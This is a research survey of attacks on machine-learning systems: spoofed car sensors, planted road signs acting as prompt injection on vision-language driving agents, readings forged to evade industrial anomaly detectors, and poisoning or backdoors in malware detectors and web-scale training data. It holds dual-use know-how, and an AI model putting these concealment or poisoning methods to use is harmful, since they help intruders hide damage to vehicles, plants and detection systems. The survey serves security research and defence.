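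Attackers can also mislead cameras with light, which leaves no physical trace. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi and colleagues projected the image of a pedestrian onto a road, and a Tesla on Autopilot braked for it. The car also stopped when a road sign appeared for a fraction of a second in an advertisement on a digital billboard. *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera* describes a drone that projected a false traffic sign, which a Mobileye 630 PRO reported to the driver as real. These images were recognisable pictures of people and signs, and the networks classified them correctly. The systems failed by treating flat images as solid objects.

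### How often the attacks work on cars people can buy

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs consistently fooled one commercial car in real driving. A result from one car model is weak evidence about others. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four popular car models from 2023 and 2024 in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), which was presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They reproduced three published methods for hiding a sign from a detector, including a later version of the stop-sign stickers. They computed the patterns on two public detection models because the carmakers' own models were secret. Using two kinds of sign, they tested 30 combinations of sign, attack, public model and car.

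The attack failed in all three runs in 28 of the 30 cases. In the other two, which involved the same car, it hid a stop sign in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers when a pattern made for one model was tested on another. The original rates did not predict which attack would work. The method with the highest original rate, 89.8%, fooled none of the four cars, while the stickers, at 18.9%, accounted for one of the two successes.

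Part of the gap comes from the difference between fooling a frame and fooling a system. Suppose a tracker accepts a reading only if at least 8 of 10 frames agree, and an altered sign fools each frame with probability 0.6. If the frames were independent, the chance of success would be

45 × 0.6⁸ × 0.4² + 10 × 0.6⁹ × 0.4 + 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.121 + 0.040 + 0.006 ≈ 17%

If frames were independent, an attack that fools most of them would therefore usually fail. But two pictures taken a twentieth of a second apart show the sign at almost the same distance, at the same angle and in the same light, so a pattern that fools one will probably fool the next. If the pattern always fooled either all ten frames or none, the chance of fooling all ten would be 60%.

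The attack's success also depends heavily on distance, which an average rate per frame doesn't show. When Wang and colleagues tested the stickers on a model they had full knowledge of, the model missed the stop sign in 100% of frames at 25 to 30 metres but in only 10% at 5 to 10 metres. The average over the whole approach was 56.8%, close to the 0.6 in the example. Yet the stickers would almost certainly fool the tracker over ten frames at the far range and almost never over ten at the near range.

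Three of the four cars also had a longer memory than researchers had assumed. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Those three cars still registered the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack must succeed during every stretch of the approach in which the car could register it. A fake sign needs to be seen in only one. If the attack succeeds in each of *m* stretches with probability *f*, and the stretches are independent, the chances are

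hiding a sign: *f*ᵐ  faking a sign: 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵐ

With five stretches and *f* = 0.5, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and faking 97%. Applying a version of this formula to the success rates measured at each distance lowered the stickers' success rate from 56.8% to 6.6%, and that of the strongest of the three hiding attacks from 87.1% to 45.1%. These estimates are rough because the formula still treats neighbouring stretches as independent, which probably makes hiding look harder than it is.

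Wang and colleagues suggest that this memory may be a major reason the attacks failed on commercial cars, but their results only partly support this. The one car without such a memory resisted all six hiding patterns for stop signs, and the car that was fooled had one. A simpler explanation for much of the gap may be that patterns computed on public models often do not carry over to a carmaker's private model. The tests were also limited to 5 mph on a sunny rooftop, with three runs each, and the researchers had to rebuild the attacks because the original code was not public. They did not test fake signs on the cars, although by their analysis these should work better.

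### Forging and erasing lidar echoes

A lidar measures distance as d = c·t/2, where t is the time between pulse and echo and c is the speed of light. If a forged echo arrives 10 nanoseconds later than the real one would have, the object seems 1.5 metres farther away. To create a false object, an attacker has to detect the lidar's pulses and predict when it will fire next.

Early experiments could forge only a few LiDAR points. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) used at most 200, so the attacker also had to exploit a weakness in the detection network to make it detect a vehicle that wasn't there. Such a fake obstacle could keep a car stopped at a traffic light and block the road behind it. Researchers had already shown serious effects on driving decisions, though in a simulator from the Chinese company Baidu.

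Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, built a better transmitter and tested it on nine lidars. They forged more than 6,000 points on the Velodyne VLP-16, a 2016 model that nearly all earlier studies had used. A car close ahead produces about 2,000 points, so an attacker with this equipment can forge the whole car without exploiting a weakness in the network. Defences that look for suspiciously sparse objects may therefore be of little use.

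Sato and colleagues measured forged points on seven lidars and could choose the shape of the points only on the VLP-16. Newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses at random or give each pulse a recognisable pattern, mainly to avoid interference from other lidars, and an attacker cannot predict either. Firing pulses blindly still produced false points, ranging from 28 on one lidar with random timing to 19,182 on another. Random timing alone is therefore a poor guide to how well a lidar resists forged points.

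The same study found a way to erase objects without prediction. The attacker fires pulses more frequently than the lidar does, so that a false echo accompanies every real one and a car's points scatter to random distances. This could remove more than 5,000 points from an area of 10 by 10 metres, enough to hide five cars.

*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) cites evidence that existing protections against this attack do not reliably stop a car from missing pedestrians. The damaged point cloud is close to random noise and keeps no trace of the original scene, so the paper's method works from the sensor's full raw signal instead. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) notes that adapted attacks still work against lidars that mark their pulses by timing alone. It describes a chip designed to accept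 only its own echoes by using settings that change randomly with every shot.

All these attacks require the attacker to keep a laser aimed at a small, moving target. *WIP: Towards Practical LiDAR Spoofing Attack against Vehicles Driving at Cruising Speeds* (2024) describes aiming from the roadside as a major unsolved problem, and *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) adds that the effect lasts only as long as the spoofing continues. A parked or slow vehicle is much easier to target than one on a motorway.

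Attackers can also target a vehicle's estimate of its own position. Many robots and some cars make this estimate by matching each lidar scan against earlier ones. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) made the estimate drift by injecting moving patterns of false points, even in city streets and indoor spaces, where plentiful landmarks had made earlier attacks fail. The researchers also exposed the attack and limited the drift by comparing the lidar estimate with one from inertial sensors, which most such vehicles already carry. These sensors measure acceleration and rotation without relying on the vehicle's surroundings.

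### Vehicles that obey written signs

Some newer research systems use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and outputs text, to make driving decisions. Developers hope that such models will apply common sense to situations missing from the training data. However, the model can also treat the text on a sign put up by a stranger as an instruction, which is a physical form of prompt injection.

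Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested this on a drone choosing where to land, a drone tracking objects, a driving agent called DriveLM and a small robotic vehicle. DriveLM correctly stopped for pedestrians in the road despite a hand-held sign that read "Go Onward". It also ignored a sign that read "Proceed", but decided to drive on when the researchers changed that sign's colours and kept the wording.

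The attack therefore searches over both wording and appearance. A program collects candidate phrases, tries them in different colours, sizes and positions on a set of images of the scene, and keeps the combinations that most often produce the wrong decision. The attacker cannot know which picture the vehicle will take, so the program uses many images for the same reason that the turtle attack averaged over transformations.

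| System | Highest reported success rate |
|---|---|
| Drone tracking objects (CloudTrack) | 95.5% |
| Driving agent (DriveLM) | 81.8% |
| Drone emergency landing, simulated | 72.8% |
| Real robotic vehicle | 87% or more |

The attack also worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of English and Spanish. Burbano and colleagues needed no access to the model's internals, but they assumed that the attacker could query the same model beforehand and knew its developer's standing instructions. None of the targets was a production car, and Wang's results give reason to doubt that these percentages would apply to one.

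A vehicle's tendency to obey written signs planted by an attacker may be harder to train away than its misreading of a stop sign with stickers on it. The stickers exploit patterns that mean nothing to a person, and a better classifier could learn to disregard them. But a vehicle that ignored all writing would miss "Road closed" and "Use left lane". Its developers therefore have to teach it which signs to obey, even though a printed sign carries no proof of who put it there.

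### Cross-checks, regulations and standards

Sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors, works well against some of these attacks. A projected pedestrian has no depth, so lidar detects only the flat road, and a car erased from the lidar's point cloud is still visible to the camera. Fusion does little against an altered speed limit sign, because lidar and radar normally cannot detect the number.

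Designers also have to decide what a car does when its sensors disagree. If one sensor's report of an obstacle is enough to make the car brake, an attacker can stop the car by fooling that sensor alone. Requiring two sensors to agree prevents this, but then an attacker who blinds one can hide a real obstacle. Many systems have no second source to check against. Keen Lab found that the Tesla it studied steered by lane lines from the cameras alone. Wang and colleagues looked at 13 major car brands whose websites or manuals mentioned sign recognition by camera, and for 12 of them found no evidence that the feature used any other source.

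Maps can supply information that lidar cannot, such as a road's speed limit. Mobileye responded to the tape experiment by saying that autonomous vehicles would not rely on sensing alone and would have crowdsourced maps and other data as a backup (Fortune, 2020). If the map lists a limit of 35 mph, the car can reject a sign reading of 85. This check is harder to apply at roadworks, where temporary signs are supposed to override the map, so an attacker can get around it by imitating one.

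UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition for approving new vehicle types in the countries that apply it, and in the European Union it has covered all new cars since July 2024. Manufacturers must show that they identify and manage cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life, monitor for attacks and respond to them. An annex lists threats they must consider, including manipulation of the information a sensor collects, for example by holding a magnet against a gearbox sensor. The regulation sets no test for altered signs or forged lidar echoes and does not specify how well a car must withstand them. A manufacturer could therefore satisfy it with a sound risk assessment and still sell a car that misreads tape. The regulation does not apply in the United States, where Wang and colleagues tested ordinary vehicles.

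ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary specification published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI components in road vehicles. It calls for developers to set safety requirements for these components, show that the training and test data are adequate for those requirements, and keep monitoring the components after release. Deliberate attacks are mainly covered by a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434. Developers who follow ISO/PAS 8800 have good reason to test a sign reader on dirty, faded and vandalised signs, but such tests may miss an attack. McAfee's own classifier read signs correctly when they were partly covered or had stickers in random places, but misread them when the researchers had calculated where to put the stickers.

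## Hiding attacks from detectors in factories

An intruder on a factory's control network can change sensor readings directly as numbers, unlike someone who alters a road sign. Operational technology (the computers, sensors and controllers that run physical plant) does little to prevent this, because industrial protocols typically have no authentication or encryption. Some operators therefore add learned detectors that look for readings inconsistent with one another. To stay hidden, an intruder must fool the detector while disturbing the process.

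### What the models do and what their mistakes cost

In a typical plant, sensors send readings to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that opens valves and starts pumps. The PLCs report to a supervisory system, where operators watch the process. In 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Australia's cyber security centre and seven other agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The guidance describes predictive models used at the controller level and above, and large language models used mostly in the business offices, on data exported from the plant.

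| Use | What the model does | What a wrong answer costs |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | Compares current readings with normal operation | A missed attack can wreck equipment, and a false alarm can stop production |
| Predictive maintenance | Estimates when a machine will fail | Staff replace sound parts, or run a failing machine until it breaks |
| Visual inspection | Sorts pictures of products into good and defective | The factory scraps good products or ships bad ones |
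| Set-point optimisation | Chooses targets, such as a temperature, for the controllers to hold | The plant wastes energy, spoils a batch or leaves its safe operating range |

Mistakes in set-point optimisation can do harm fastest when controllers act on the model's output without waiting for a person. CISA warns that problems with such systems can escalate before operators notice them. False alarms do harm more slowly, by distracting operators, which can lead to further human error.

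### How a reconstruction-based detector works

Much of the published research concerns anomaly detectors, and many of these work by reconstruction. Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, attacked one that works as follows:

1. Engineers record the plant's readings during normal operation.
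2. They train an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input, on these records. It picks up which readings usually occur together.
3. In operation, the network receives the current readings x and outputs a reconstruction x′. The detector computes the average squared error, ‖x − x′‖² / n, where n is the number of readings.
4. If the error stays above a threshold for long enough, the detector raises an alarm. The designers set the threshold so that 99.5% of the errors on normal data fell below it.

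This method needs no examples of attacks, which are hard to collect without damaging a plant.

Suppose a neural network detector monitors a tank's level, inflow, outflow and pump power, all scaled from 0 to 1, and raises an alarm when its reconstruction error exceeds 0.01. An intruder overfills the tank, so the level reads 0.9 while the others read 0.5. The network has learned that the four readings normally move together, so it reconstructs the level as 0.5. The mean squared error is 0.4² / 4 = 0.04, which triggers the alarm. If the intruder instead reports a level of 0.6 and the reconstruction stays at 0.5, the error is 0.1² / 4 = 0.0025, and the tank overflows without triggering the alarm.

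### Replaying old readings

An older way to hide an attack is to record readings while the plant runs normally and play them back during the attack. The best-known example is Stuxnet, malware that changed the speed of nuclear centrifuges while the monitoring system received false readings.

Replay works well if the intruder controls every reading, because yesterday's readings agree with one another. If the intruder replays only some of them, they can contradict today's live readings. If the replayed tank level is 0.2 and today's other readings imply 0.5, the error in the example is 0.3² / 4 = 0.0225, and the replay sets off the alarm.

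Erba and colleagues compared replay with two calculated attacks on a simulated water network (43 readings) and on WADI, a physical water-distribution testbed in Singapore (82 readings). In both calculated attacks, the intruder falsified readings on their way from the PLCs to the supervisory system. The PLCs still received true values, so the false ones only had to evade the detector. The table gives the share of attacked time steps that the detector flagged.

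| Readings the intruder could falsify | Method | Simulated network | WADI testbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No concealment | 60% | 68% |
| All | Replay | 0% | 7% |
| All | Search with full knowledge of the detector | 14% | 7% |
| All | Learned imitation of normal readings | 14% | 31% |
| Those of one PLC | Replay | 36% | 64% |
| Those of one PLC | Search with full knowledge of the detector | 34% | 12% |
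| Those of one PLC | Learned imitation of normal readings | 34% | 36% |

The paper concludes that replay fails unless the intruder controls at least 95% of the readings. That holds for one series of tests on the simulated network, where partial replay made detection more likely until the intruder controlled 40 of the 43 readings. But replaying one PLC's readings on the same network cut detection almost as much as the calculated attacks did, so which readings the intruder controls seems to matter as much as how many.

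### Calculating readings that the detector accepts

An attacker with full knowledge of the detector finds the reading with the largest error, tries other values from that reading's normal range, and keeps a change if the error falls. The attacker repeats this until the total error drops below the detector's threshold. On WADI, falsifying four of the 82 readings cut detection from 68% to 12%.

The learned attack needs much less information. The intruder eavesdrops on normal traffic and trains another autoencoder on it. During the attack, this autoencoder takes about 5 milliseconds to turn the disturbed readings into similar ones that look normal. The intruder never queries the detector, because doing so might raise an alarm. Training on sixteen hours of normal WADI traffic was enough to cut detection to 24%, and the attack also worked against two detectors with other designs on the simulated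 network.

Erba and colleagues also ran their attacks live on WADI. They disturbed the process in five ways, of which the detector caught four without concealment and none with either calculated attack running. WADI has real pumps and tanks but no customers, the test gave the intruder control of all the readings, and the researchers simulated the interception of network traffic. The trial shows that the calculations are fast enough for a running process, but it is weaker evidence of how hard it would be to gain that access at a working utility.

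Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, used data from SWaT, a scaled-down water-treatment plant in Singapore. Its operators recorded seven days of normal running and four days during which they launched 36 attacks, such as making a tank overflow. The detector predicts the next reading from earlier ones and adds up the prediction errors. An intruder who has a copy of the model can easily reduce the error for one sensor to zero by reporting the model's prediction as the next reading. The attack may still be detectable from other sensors, so the researchers adjusted the readings further with a gradient-based search of the kind used against malware detectors.

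| | Flow and level sensors only | Sensors, pumps and valves |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected without concealment | 24 of 34 | 29 of 34 |
| Detected attacks that the researchers then hid | 23 | 27 |
| Average number of readings falsified | 2.87 of 12 | 3.74 of 26 |

The researchers merged back-to-back attacks, which reduced the total from 36 to 34. In the harder setting, replay needed 10.26 readings on average and failed to hide six attacks.

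The intruder in these tests knew a great deal, including how the plant would behave throughout the attack except for the random noise in each sensor. When the researchers trained a new detector with the same design and data, 18 of the 23 concealed attacks in the easier setting still escaped detection, but only 15 of the 27 in the harder one did. An intruder without the exact model would therefore have risked discovery fairly often.

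### When the controller receives the same false reading

An attack is much harder to hide if the intruder has tampered with the sensor itself or its cable, because the PLC and the detector then receive the same false value. That value has to drive the process off course while looking normal to the detector. Zizzo and colleagues cite an earlier study that found no effective attack under these conditions, even for an intruder with full knowledge of the detector and of future readings.

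In *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020) tried to hide attacks by poisoning the detector's training data. Plants change over time, so operators may retrain a detector on recent readings. An intruder can then feed it gradually shifting values until it classifies the planned attack as normal. The researchers simulated seven of the SWaT attacks, each involving one falsified tank-level sensor. The simpler of their two methods hid six attacks from the detector in every configuration they reported, using 1 to 39 poisoned sequences. With a strict threshold, the seventh succeeded only when the detector processed two time steps at once.

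Much of this success depended on the detector's lax default threshold of 0.2. The researchers found that a threshold of 0.05 would have caused no false alarms on the same data. Lower thresholds made poisoning slower and sometimes impossible. Examining longer sequences also helped the defense and reduced the detector's overall score by only 2–4%. The researchers tested the attack only on recorded data and assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the detector. The attack also required too much computation to run in real time.

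Someone who can tamper with a plant's archives can more easily hide an attack by slipping readings from past attacks into the records of normal operation. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, tested this on 11 detectors using SWaT data. They scored each by F1, which combines missed attacks and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The best detector on clean data, an autoencoder that reads sequences, fell from 0.88 to 0.44 after they added attack readings equal to 1% of its training data. Principal component analysis, a much simpler method, started at 0.81 and never lost more than 0.05. But even with clean data it missed 31% of attack readings, compared with 20% for the autoencoder, so an operator who chooses it accepts more missed attacks in normal use to protect against tampering that may never happen.

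### Blind spots in newer detectors

Newer detectors often use graph neural networks, which judge each sensor partly by its neighbours. *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (Xaviar and Ardakanian, 2025) describes an attack that alters a few neighbouring sensors but not the target. On three datasets, including SWaT, the attack reduced the detectors' F1 scores by 36% to 50% on average. It could hide a real anomaly at the target or create a false alarm there. Guarding only the most critical sensor is therefore a weak defence with such a detector.

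In *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors*, Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues (2026) studied predictive maintenance using data from a hydraulic test rig, where models estimate the condition of a cooler, a valve, a pump and an accumulator from 17 sensor channels. CISA's guidance gives a fictional example of such a system and names early replacement of equipment as the risk. Chebolu and colleagues studied the opposite error, in which the model rates a worn part as healthier than it is.

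They measured how much an intruder must reveal to the detector for each unit of harm:

Γ = min ‖Jb‖, over all changes b for which u·b = 1

Here b is the change to the readings, J describes how the detector's error responds to it, and u describes how the maintenance prediction responds. Suppose a detector only checks that two thermometers agree, so J = (1, −1), while the prediction depends on their sum, so u = (1, 1). Raising both readings by 0.5 gives u·b = 1 and Jb = 0. The prediction changes but the detector's error does not, so Γ is zero.

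One detector on the rig flagged 82.8% of random changes to a single channel. But when the researchers paired each maintenance prediction with sets of one to four channels, Γ was zero, which indicates a blind spot, for 64.7% of the pairs. Attacks designed to reveal as little as possible turned 12% to 17% of correct predictions into falsely reassuring ones, and about half of all these attacks set off an alarm. The formula for Γ is exact only for small changes, so a blind spot does not guarantee a successful attack. Still, the results show that tests with random errors are a poor measure of protection against an intruder who chooses the errors.

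The power grid has a similar problem. In *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid* (2026), a generative network produced false readings consistent with the grid's physics. Averaged across detectors, the attack escaped detection 82% of the time with 10% of sensors compromised, 89% with 60%, and 78% with all of them. Compromising ten times as many sensors therefore did not make the attack clearly harder to detect.

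### Why an intruder would bother

An intruder inside the control network can often do harm without fooling any model. One command to a PLC may stop a pump or open a valve, and if the damage takes seconds, an alarm comes too late. Detectors also miss many attacks that nobody has tried to hide. Zizzo's stronger detector still missed 5 of the 34 SWaT attacks, and the one on WADI missed one disturbance in five. A plant with an unsecured network would probably gain more from securing it than from hardening its detector.

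Operators install a detector to catch someone who has already got past the other protections. If that person can evade it by falsifying three or four readings, the detector fails in the situation it was installed for. Concealment matters most when the damage is slow. In one of the SWaT attacks, the attacker raised the reported water level by a millimetre every second so that the plant would drain the real tank and damage a pump. An alarm in the first few minutes could have let an operator step in.

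### Physical checks, independent sensors and people

Some relationships between readings follow from physics, and engineers can check them without training a model. If a tank with a floor area of 2 square metres takes in 3 cubic metres of water an hour and lets out 1, its level rises 1 metre an hour. If an intruder fakes a flat level reading, it contradicts the flow meters, so the intruder has to falsify at least one of those as well. An intruder who controls all three sensors can still make their readings agree.

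Learned detectors do not reliably discover such relationships. In *No Need to Know Physics*, Erba and Tippenhauer (2020) used simple false signals to defeat three of the four published detectors they tested. In some cases they only had to report a constant value throughout the attack, which a human operator could have spotted. They attributed the fourth detector's resistance to its checks that readings were consistent with one another and over time. The power-grid study also found that adding measures of physical consistency helped graph-based detectors catch attacks they had often missed.

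An independent sensor helps only if the intruder cannot reach it. Kravchik and colleagues point out that the duplicate sensors plants install to guard against faults often share a location, a supplier and the same protection, so someone who can tamper with one can probably tamper with the other. Chebolu and colleagues showed the value of separate checks for a model that predicts crop yields from five sources of data. Six combinations of sources left harmful blind spots. A direct check on fertiliser use reduced these to two, and a further check on planted area removed the rest.

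Real sensor readings are slightly noisy, so detectors can also flag readings that lack noise. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) proposes this method for identifying generated power-grid readings. An adaptive attacker could add noise, so this check is better used alongside others than alone.

CISA's guidance relies heavily on people. It recommends training staff to check a model's output against other evidence, such as vibration, voltage or what they can see and hear. It also recommends that plants be able to fall back on conventional automation or manual control, which requires operators to keep practising skills that automation tends to erode. The guidance calls for a person to be involved wherever AI actively controls equipment, and states that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".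 This is sensible advice against concealed attacks, because a person who inspects a tank in person does not depend on falsified readings, but it is harder to follow at a remote pumping station with no staff on site.

The guidance is voluntary and covers ordinary failures, such as models that grow less accurate over time, in more detail than deliberate deception. The agencies advise operators to include adversarial inputs and data poisoning in their threat models, and to test AI systems on separate equipment before using them in production. They also recommend sending data out of the control network without giving outside systems permanent access to that network. The exported data needs protection too, because the agencies warn that attackers can use centralised operational data to plan more targeted damage, and the learned attack on WADI needed only 16 hours of operational data.

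## Biasing a model through its training data

Most of the attacks described so far leave the model unchanged, so the attacker has to disguise every malicious file, sign or sensor reading. Someone who can influence the training data can change the model itself, as in the experiments that fed a water plant's detector slowly shifting tank levels. Biasing a model means poisoning its training data so that its decisions shift in the attacker's favour while it still appears to work. People may poison data for other reasons, including protest or extortion, but a spammer or intruder usually gains most from biasing.

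### How an attacker's data gets in

Many security models learn from data that strangers supply. Mail providers train their filters partly on which messages users mark as "spam" or "not spam", and spammers can open accounts and mark messages too.

Malware detectors learn largely from shared threat feeds. Severi, Meyer and colleagues explain in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020) that a good detector needs tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files, and that harmless programs are especially hard to cover because they vary so much. Security companies therefore get files from services such as VirusTotal, where anyone can submit a file and antivirus engines' verdicts serve as labels. This lets attackers submit files of their choice, though they usually can't control how those files are labelled.

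Developers of language and image models collect much of their data from the web. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to exploit this. One targets large image datasets, which are often just lists of web addresses that each developer downloads from later. If a domain on the list has expired, an attacker can buy it and put different images there. The researchers estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of the 400 million captioned images it lists.

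The other way uses Wikipedia, which publishes snapshots of its text on a predictable schedule. An attacker can edit an article just before the snapshot, which then preserves the edit even if volunteers undo it minutes later. Carlini's team estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text this way. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) adds that this much text would make up about 0.27% of Dolma, a public dataset for training language models.

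Companies also pay outside contractors to label data and write example answers. An attacker could take such a job, though Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied this route less.

Security models are more exposed to poisoning than most because they go out of date quickly. Malware authors write new programs and companies change their software, so a detector trained on last year's files becomes less accurate, a problem researchers call concept drift. Vendors respond by retraining often, which gives poisoned data repeated chances to get in. Some vendors use learned tools to detect drift, and *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies attacks on those tools.

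### What poisoned data can do

An indiscriminate attack makes a model's decisions worse in general, not just on chosen inputs. In the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, for example, Nelson and colleagues filled messages with ordinary words. When these messages made up 1% of the training mail, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate messages.

A targeted attack aims to make the model misclassify particular inputs. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who wants to stop a customer from seeing a rival's bid. The contractor sends the customer spam containing words that the bid will probably use, such as the rival's name and products, and the filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam. The researchers tested this by adding 300 attack messages to an inbox of 5,000. An attacker who guessed only 30% of the words in the target message changed the filter's classification of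 60% of targets, though this percentage is rough because they tested just 20.

A backdoor has no visible effect until its trigger appears. The attacker can reuse the trigger on any number of malicious inputs, including ones created after the model was trained. A defender who tests the model on ordinary data will probably notice indiscriminate damage but can easily miss a targeted attack or a backdoor.

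All of these attacks pose the same mathematical problem, which has two levels. The attacker adds poisoned data P to the clean data D, the defender trains a model on both, and the attacker's success depends on the trained model:

choose P to maximise G(θ*), where θ* is the θ that minimises L(θ; D ∪ P)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, L is the training error, and G measures what the attacker wants, such as the share of legitimate mail that the filter blocks. The attacker can influence θ* only through P.

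Suppose a detector scores each program from 0 to 10 for how heavily it is compressed, and flags anything above the midpoint between the average harmless score and the average malicious score. Its training data contains 100 harmless programs that average 2 and malware that averages 8, so its threshold is 5. It therefore catches the attacker's program, which scores 6. The attacker then submits 60 harmless programs that score 8, and the antivirus engines correctly label them harmless. The harmless average rises to (100 × 2 + 60 × 8) / 160 = 4.25, and the threshold rises to 6.125. The attacker's program now passes, although every label in the training data is correct.

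Real models are much harder to steer, because testing each possible P means training the model again. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, 2012) used gradients to calculate how moving a poisoned point would change the trained classifier's errors. They assumed that the attacker knew the training data, which they acknowledged was generally unrealistic, but pointed out that an attacker could use similar data instead.

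### How fast an attacker can move a detector

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how much poisoned data it takes to mislead one simple detector. The detector represents normal web requests as points and stores their average, called the centre. It accepts a new request if it lies within a distance R of the centre and flags any other. To keep up with legitimate changes in traffic, it updates the centre with each request it accepts.

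Suppose the detector has learned from n = 1,000 points, and the attacker wants it to accept a malicious request at a distance of 3R from its centre. The centre has to move 2R towards that request. The detector learns only from points it accepts, so the attacker's best choice is a point exactly on the boundary, in the direction of the malicious request. The detector accepts it and the centre moves slightly, taking the boundary with it. The attacker then submits a point on the new boundary, and so on.

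Assume for now that every new point comes from the attacker. If the detector keeps all its data, the first poisoned point is one of 1,001 and moves the centre by R/1,001. The next moves it by R/1,002. After *i* points, the centre has moved

R × (1/1,001 + 1/1,002 + … + 1/(1,000 + *i*)) ≈ R × ln(1 + *i*/1,000)

Setting this equal to 2R gives *i* = 1,000 × (e² − 1), or about 6,400 points.

Many detectors instead give each update a fixed weight of 1/n, so that old data gradually loses its influence. Each poisoned point then moves the centre by R/1,000, and the attacker needs only 2,000 points.

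| Distance the centre must move | Points needed if the detector keeps all data | Points needed at fixed weight 1/n |
|---|---|---|
| R | 1,700 | 1,000 |
| 2R | 6,400 | 2,000 |
| 3R | 19,100 | 3,000 |
| 5R | 147,400 | 5,000 |

A detector that adapts quickly to legitimate changes in traffic therefore also adapts quickly to an attacker. With a fixed weight, raising n to 10,000 would make the attack take ten times as many points, but the detector would also respond ten times more slowly to those changes. If the detector keeps all its data, an attacker needs a very large number of points to reach a distant target, but eventually the detector hardly responds to anything new.

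In practice, honest traffic pulls the centre back. If the attacker supplies a share ν of the new points, they push the centre forward by νR/n per step on average. The honest points pull it back by (1 − ν)d/n, where d is the distance it has already moved. The two balance at

d = R × ν / (1 − ν)

An attacker who controls 5% of the traffic can therefore move the centre by at most about 0.05R on average, however long the attack lasts. To move it 2R, the attacker would need to control two-thirds of all traffic.

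Real attacks can be much closer to normal traffic than this example assumes. Kloft and Laskov measured 20 kinds of web exploit and found that they lay only 0.06R to 0.18R outside the boundary. The formula implies that an attacker would have to supply between 5.5% and 15% of the traffic to hide them. For one exploit the formula predicted 15.2%, and in a simulation the attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. Supplying that much traffic would be hard on a busy site but might be easy on a quiet one.

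The formula also assumes that the detector keeps accepting honest requests. As the centre moves, some honest requests fall outside the boundary, where they set off false alarms and no longer help pull the centre back. Kloft and Laskov suggest monitoring the false-alarm rate and suspending updates if it passes a limit, such as the 0.5% used in their tests.

### Poisoning a network detector over several weeks

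Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *ANTIDOTE*, poisoned a more complex detector, which monitors the main links of a large network. The detector uses principal component analysis to learn the main ways traffic on the links rises and falls together, and flags traffic that does not fit. Before flooding a victim with traffic along one route, their attacker adds varying amounts of extra traffic to that route so that the detector learns to treat large swings there as normal.

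Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of floods. It missed 28% after one week in which the attacker increased traffic on the route's links by an average of 10%. This attacker knew only how much traffic was entering the network at the start of the route.

In a slower version of the attack, the attacker raised the traffic by 5% each week, and after three weeks the detector missed 50% of floods. To reach the same miss rate in one week, the attacker had to add about 18%, a more conspicuous increase. Before each weekly retraining, the detector discarded the traffic it had flagged, but this removed only about 5% of what the attacker had added when the traffic grew by 5% a week or less.

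The researchers used real traffic for the one-week test but simulated the longer one, because even without an attack the detector worked inconsistently from week to week on their real data. Their simulated traffic was unusually steady, which should have made poisoning easier to spot. The result is a serious warning about this detector, but other designs may do better. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, reported that neural detectors in industrial plants were harder to poison than models in other fields. Kravchik later poisoned a detector for the SWaT water plant, which suggests that this resistance depends on the attack method and the detector's threshold.

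### Backdoors in malware detectors

Severi and colleagues planted a backdoor in a malware detector without mislabelling any files. The attacker alters harmless programs so that they share a chosen combination of features, then submits them to a threat feed. Antivirus engines correctly label them harmless, and a detector trained on them learns to associate that combination with harmless programs. The attacker later gives malware the same combination so that the detector classifies it as harmless.

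In one experiment, researchers poisoned the training data of a tree-based malware detector by planting a trigger in 6,000 of its 600,000 programs. The trigger involved only eight of the 2,351 features. The detector had caught all of the test malware before the attack, but caught less than 3% of it once it carried the trigger. Accuracy on ordinary files fell by less than 0.1 percentage points on average, so routine testing would probably have missed the problem.

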